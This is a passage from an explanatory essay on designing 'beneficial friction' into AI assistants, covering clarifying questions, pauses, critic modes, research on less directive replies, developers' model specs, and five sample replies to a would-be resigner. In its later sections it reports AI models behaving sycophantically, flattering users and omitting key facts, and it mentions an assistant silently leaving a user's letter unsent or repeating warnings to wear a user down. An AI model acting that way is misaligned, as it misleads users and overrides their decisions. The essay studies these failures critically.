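Questions helped most with the chores and cut the average number of physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1. The model did worse with all three types of friction together than with none. İnan and colleagues suspect that it ran out of steps. It spent an average of 13.2 steps talking, or 26.4% of the total, which implies a limit of 50. People also run out of patience, but friction doesn't always make a conversation longer. The booking conversations averaged 4.8 turns both with no added friction and with all three types.

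A simulated user answers every question and never gets annoyed, so these results don't show how much friction people would accept. In the chores task, the model with no friction could not talk to the user, so some of the benefit of questions may have come simply from being able to communicate.

A sensible rule is for an assistant to ask a question only when different answers would lead to different advice. "How many months could you live on your savings?" fits this rule. "Have you thought about how disappointed your parents will be?" is an argument, and phrasing it as a question makes it harder to dispute. An assistant can reduce the risk of manipulating people this way by explaining why it is asking.

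### Pausing before a costly step

Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, studies beneficial friction in work with generative AI. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines it as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps". Gosline and a team at the consultancy Accenture ran a field experiment with 140 of the firm's research professionals. According to Fortune (2024), each wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. A tool highlighted parts of the output as correct, possibly wrong or incomplete, and some participants saw more highlighting than others.

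MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that added friction could make work more accurate without significantly increasing the time it took. A medium amount of highlighting made people examine the text more closely without slowing them down much.

The experiment supports pointing people to a doubtful passage, which is different from making them wait. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline says that participants in one study who met "small delays or prompts encouraging review" caught more errors, but that description combines delays with prompts, so it doesn't show that waiting alone helps. Drosos and colleagues' written criticisms of an AI's suggestions had no such clear benefit, perhaps because a highlight shows people exactly what to check. It is also easier to check a summary for errors than to verify a career decision.

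The timing of a pause probably matters. Gosline says that once people have seen an AI's suggestion, about 60% to 80% of their final work mirrors it, and recommends intervening before the output appears or immediately afterwards. For the accountant, that means the assistant would bring up her savings before showing her a polished resignation letter.

A pause is worth its cost when

*m* × *c* × *L* > *t*,

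where *m* is the chance that the step is a mistake, *c* is the chance that the pause leads the user to notice, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *t* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that an assistant is about to send the accountant's resignation, that there is a 20% chance she will regret it, and that a pause would prevent a quarter of such mistakes. If each mistake costs her 40 days' pay, the pause is worth two days' pay on average and takes perhaps a minute. For a routine email with a 2% chance of an error that takes ten minutes to fix, the same pause would save three seconds.

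Assistants should therefore pause rarely, especially since Gosline warns that people soon get used to friction and stop noticing it. Each unnecessary pause could lower *c* for the important ones. According to MIT Sloan, Gosline advises looking for the points in a process where friction would help. The pause should also end when the user says so. If the accountant confirms that she wants to send the letter, further warnings would be an attempt to wear her down.

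### Several views, or a critic on request

Musi and colleagues propose showing users four "parrots" with different roles. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, the Cynical one attacks their arguments, the Eclectic one offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian one points out fallacies. In sample conversations about getting a new smartphone, the user's reason was that all their friends had one. Claude's Aristotelian parrot identified this as an appeal to popularity, while the Eclectic parrot asked whether the old phone had become slow. This was a position paper, and the researchers did not test whether the parrots improved anyone's reasoning.

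One model plays all four parts, so the parrots may well share its mistakes. A developer could get more independent views by sending the question to models from different companies, without letting any of them see the others' answers. Even those models share many errors, and none of them would know about the accountant's bonus unless she mentioned it.

If an assistant shows several views, users can pick the one they wanted all along. Tying each view to a fact the user can check would help. For example, "Resign now if you could live on your savings for six months" is harder to misuse than "some people would resign now".

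A critic mode is the simplest answer to the charge of paternalism, because the user decides when to be challenged. After withdrawing its flattering update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that "users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves". A critic mode would not help people who never turn it on, so the default assistant would still have to mention serious problems. Ideally, the mode would change how hard the assistant looks for objections, and users who want rudeness could turn it on separately.

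An assistant asked for criticism will sometimes raise weak objections because it has to raise something. The developer could have the model write an ordinary assessment first, then generate the criticism separately and mark the points that appear in both. The accountant would then see that the assistant would have mentioned her savings anyway, but raised the objection about her CV only because she asked for criticism. She could give the first more weight and still check the second.

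### Consent, context and framing

Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonistic AI responsibly. *Consent* means that users opt in, and Cai and colleagues suspect that being in control also makes the antagonism beneficial. *Context* means choosing a suitable time and place, and considering whether the person is psychologically ready. *Framing* means giving the antagonism a purpose or a story, such as a role-play in which the user practises for a difficult conversation.

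These conditions are for systems that may be hostile, and milder friction needs less protection. For example, an assistant doesn't need special permission to mention that the accountant's savings will last two months. The next three cases show where the conditions help and where they don't.

A founder asks an assistant to attack a pitch before a meeting with investors. The founder has consented, the assistant's role as a sceptical investor frames the criticism, and the context is good if there is still time to change the pitch. An hour before the meeting, a list of fundamental flaws might only cause panic. Cai and colleagues also distinguish argumentative antagonism, which opposes someone's ideas, from personal antagonism, which attacks their behaviour, appearance or character. The founder asked for the first, and telling them that they look like a failure would not improve the pitch.

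Suppose a man whose wife has just died tells an assistant that he should have made her see a doctor sooner. He has not asked for criticism, is in no state to use it, and has no decision to make that an objection could improve. Criticism would be inappropriate however the assistant framed it. The assistant can comfort him without claiming to know that an earlier visit would have made no difference. If he then asks for help selling the house within a week, the assistant could reasonably ask whether he has to sell so soon. That question is also a form of friction, but he can answer it or ignore it.

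The third person believes that the neighbours are sending threats through the television, and wants help confronting them. Consent is a poor safeguard here, because someone might gladly switch on a critic mode to prove that a delusion can withstand criticism. Role-play could make it harder to separate the story from the belief. All three conditions are therefore reasons to avoid antagonism, but agreeing with the person could lead to a dangerous confrontation. Setting out several perspectives would be little better if one of them treated the threats as real.

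The assistant could acknowledge that the experience sounds frightening, say once and calmly that it doesn't think the television is carrying threats, and decline to help with the confrontation. It could then encourage the person to contact a doctor or someone they trust, or the emergency services if anyone might get hurt. The history of confrontation in addiction treatment suggests that arguing repeatedly would mostly lead the person to defend the belief. An assistant may also fail to recognise a delusion from text alone, particularly if the story is plausible.

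Some participants in Cai and colleagues' workshop wanted systems to judge a user's readiness automatically. One team imagined Tough Love, which would give brutal feedback at work and might use brain measurements to find when people were most open to suggestion. Cai and colleagues warn that such data cannot accurately measure what someone is experiencing. Even accurate measurements would create a risk of manipulation, since an adviser that waits until people are suggestible can persuade them with a bad argument. Asking users whether now is a good time is safer, though they may still be hurt even if they agree and can stop whenever they like.

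### Deciding less for the user

An assistant can also be paternalistic by telling people what to do whenever they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested two ways to make models do this less. They call a reply *oracular* if it directly gives an interpretation, a decision or a ready-made text. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one is oracular, but giving them facts about PhD programmes or helping them think about what they want is not.

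The first method added a sentence about the user's goal to each prompt. Models gave fewer oracular replies when the stated goal was to work the matter out alone, and more when it was to get a fast answer. In another version, the models chose the goal. Three large commercial models chose a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 0% to 8% for four small open models. Telling models to think about users' long-term goals did not reduce oracular replies enough.

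The second method, *direct preference optimisation*, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. Cheng, Lam and colleagues used 6,821 messages to which the original reply was oracular. They rejected that reply and had another model write a less oracular one as the preferred version. For each pair, the training tries to raise

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (*a* − *b*))),

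where *a* is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the model has become to write the preferred reply since training began, and *b* is the same for the rejected reply. The value starts at 0.5, when *a* and *b* are both zero, and reaches 0.88 when *a* − *b* is 20. That sounds like a huge change, but an average difference of 0.1 per word is enough over a reply of 200 words.

The training reduced oracular replies in the four open models about as much as prompting did. However, an automatic judge gave the lowest quality scores to the models that became least oracular. Cheng, Lam and colleagues suggest that such judges give higher scores for immediate help, and so give lower scores to a model that asks a clarifying question.

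People's ratings partly support this. The researchers showed 198 raters pairs of original and retrained replies. When asked for their immediate preference, raters chose the retrained reply 46% of the time, significantly less than half. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53.1% of the time. Changing the question raised the share by 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 12.9), but 53.1% was not reliably above chance, so raters had no clear preference for the retrained replies even when asked about the benefit those replies were meant to provide. The study did not test whether people who used such a model made better decisions or relied on it less.

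Deciding less for people can conflict with being candid. "I think resigning on Friday would be a mistake" is oracular by this definition, and the accountant may need to hear it. A model that learned to avoid every verdict could hide a serious concern among open-ended questions. The assistant could avoid this by separating the facts from the recommendation. It can always volunteer that her savings will last two months, and add its opinion if she asks for one or if the likely harm is serious.

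Cheng, Lam and colleagues also tested a report delivered outside the conversation. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories and were shown how often they had asked AI for judgments and decisions. They had underestimated how much they did this, and after seeing the report, many were surprised or dissatisfied and intended to do it less. An assistant could offer a similar report every few months without interrupting anyone during a decision. It remains to be seen whether people would follow through on their intentions.

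### What developers ask of their models

Developers already call for some friction in the documents they publish about how their models should behave. In early 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The company revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

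Two of the five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec bear directly on advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's knowledge and uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on paternalism. OpenAI writes that a model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. Someone about to send an angry email, for example, might later regret it. The model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it may not act as though users have changed their minds just because it expects them to. Under this guidance, an assistant could warn the accountant before sending her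 letter, but could not quietly leave it unsent.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people know they may regret sending one. It is harder to say how often an assistant should raise a concern again after the user has dismissed it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may therefore phrase bad news kindly but should not mislead people to spare their feelings. Anthropic also wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping its values consistent. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under that principle,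 the accountant would also make the final decision about the letter.

Consistency will be harder as assistants remember more about their users. The revised Spec covers how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, and that style should now depend more on users' preferences. If the accountant mentioned her savings in an earlier conversation, memory could give an assistant the frank friend's main advantage. But an assistant that remembers she dislikes criticism might stop mentioning problems. A consistent assistant would use that memory to choose its words and still tell her about the money.

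These documents describe how developers want models to behave, but models do not always comply. KIberblick reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The written rules would already prevent much of what critics of agreeable AI object to if models followed them, so the bigger problem is getting models to comply.

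### One question, five answers

Suppose the accountant asks whether to resign on Friday. She writes that she can't stand her office any longer, has 6,000 in savings, spends 3,000 a month, and has no other job lined up. The table gives five possible replies.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | It takes courage to put yourself first, and you know better than anyone when a job is wrong for you. Shall I draft the letter? |
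| Neutral | Resigning would get you out of a stressful situation and give you time to apply elsewhere. Staying would keep your income while you look. It depends on what matters most to you. |
| Receptive disagreement | That office sounds miserable, and I can see why you want to leave. I wouldn't resign on Friday, because your savings will last two months and finding a job could take longer. Could you bear to stay while you apply? |
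| Blunt | Don't resign on Friday. Your savings will last two months and you have no offer. Find a job first. |
| Three differing views | Stay until you have an offer if you can't cut your spending, because your savings will last two months. Ask about a transfer if the problem is your manager and not the work. Leave now if the job is making you ill and someone could support you. |

The sycophantic reply is pleasant and saves her time. If she had already thought about the money and made up her mind, the offer to draft the letter might be the most useful thing in the table. But the assistant had all the figures it needed to see the problem and didn't mention it.

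The neutral reply doesn't push her in either direction, which protects her from the assistant's mistakes. It also omits the two months, so it is balanced but not very informative. She may take it as quiet approval, as people often did when they described their quarrels and got neutral replies.

Receptive disagreement gives her the fact, a recommendation and a way to act on it, and shows that the assistant has understood why she wants to go. The main risk is that she remembers the sympathy and forgets the warning, so the warning has to be as definite as in the blunt reply. The assistant could also be wrong about her prospects. Because it gives its reason, she can correct it, for example by explaining that two firms have already asked her to apply.

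The blunt reply gives the same warning in fewer words and is hard to misread. Some people would prefer it, and a user who has asked for bluntness should get it. The case for making it the default is weaker, because the blunt political chatbot moderated views no more than the receptive one and left people much less willing to talk to it again. In the blunt reply, the assistant also assumes that she can bear to stay, whereas in the receptive reply it asks about this.

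The three views are the most likely to include something she hasn't considered, such as a transfer. Each comes with a condition, which makes it harder for her to simply choose the one she prefers. But they take more effort to use, they don't show which option the assistant thinks is best, and if one model wrote all three, they aren't independent opinions.

For most people in her position, receptive disagreement seems the best default, and the assistant can offer the three views if she wants to explore further. But its reply should depend on her circumstances. If she had 60,000 in savings and a signed offer starting in a month, the assistant should tell her that resigning on Friday looks fine, as long as she checks her notice period and whether leaving would lose her the bonus.
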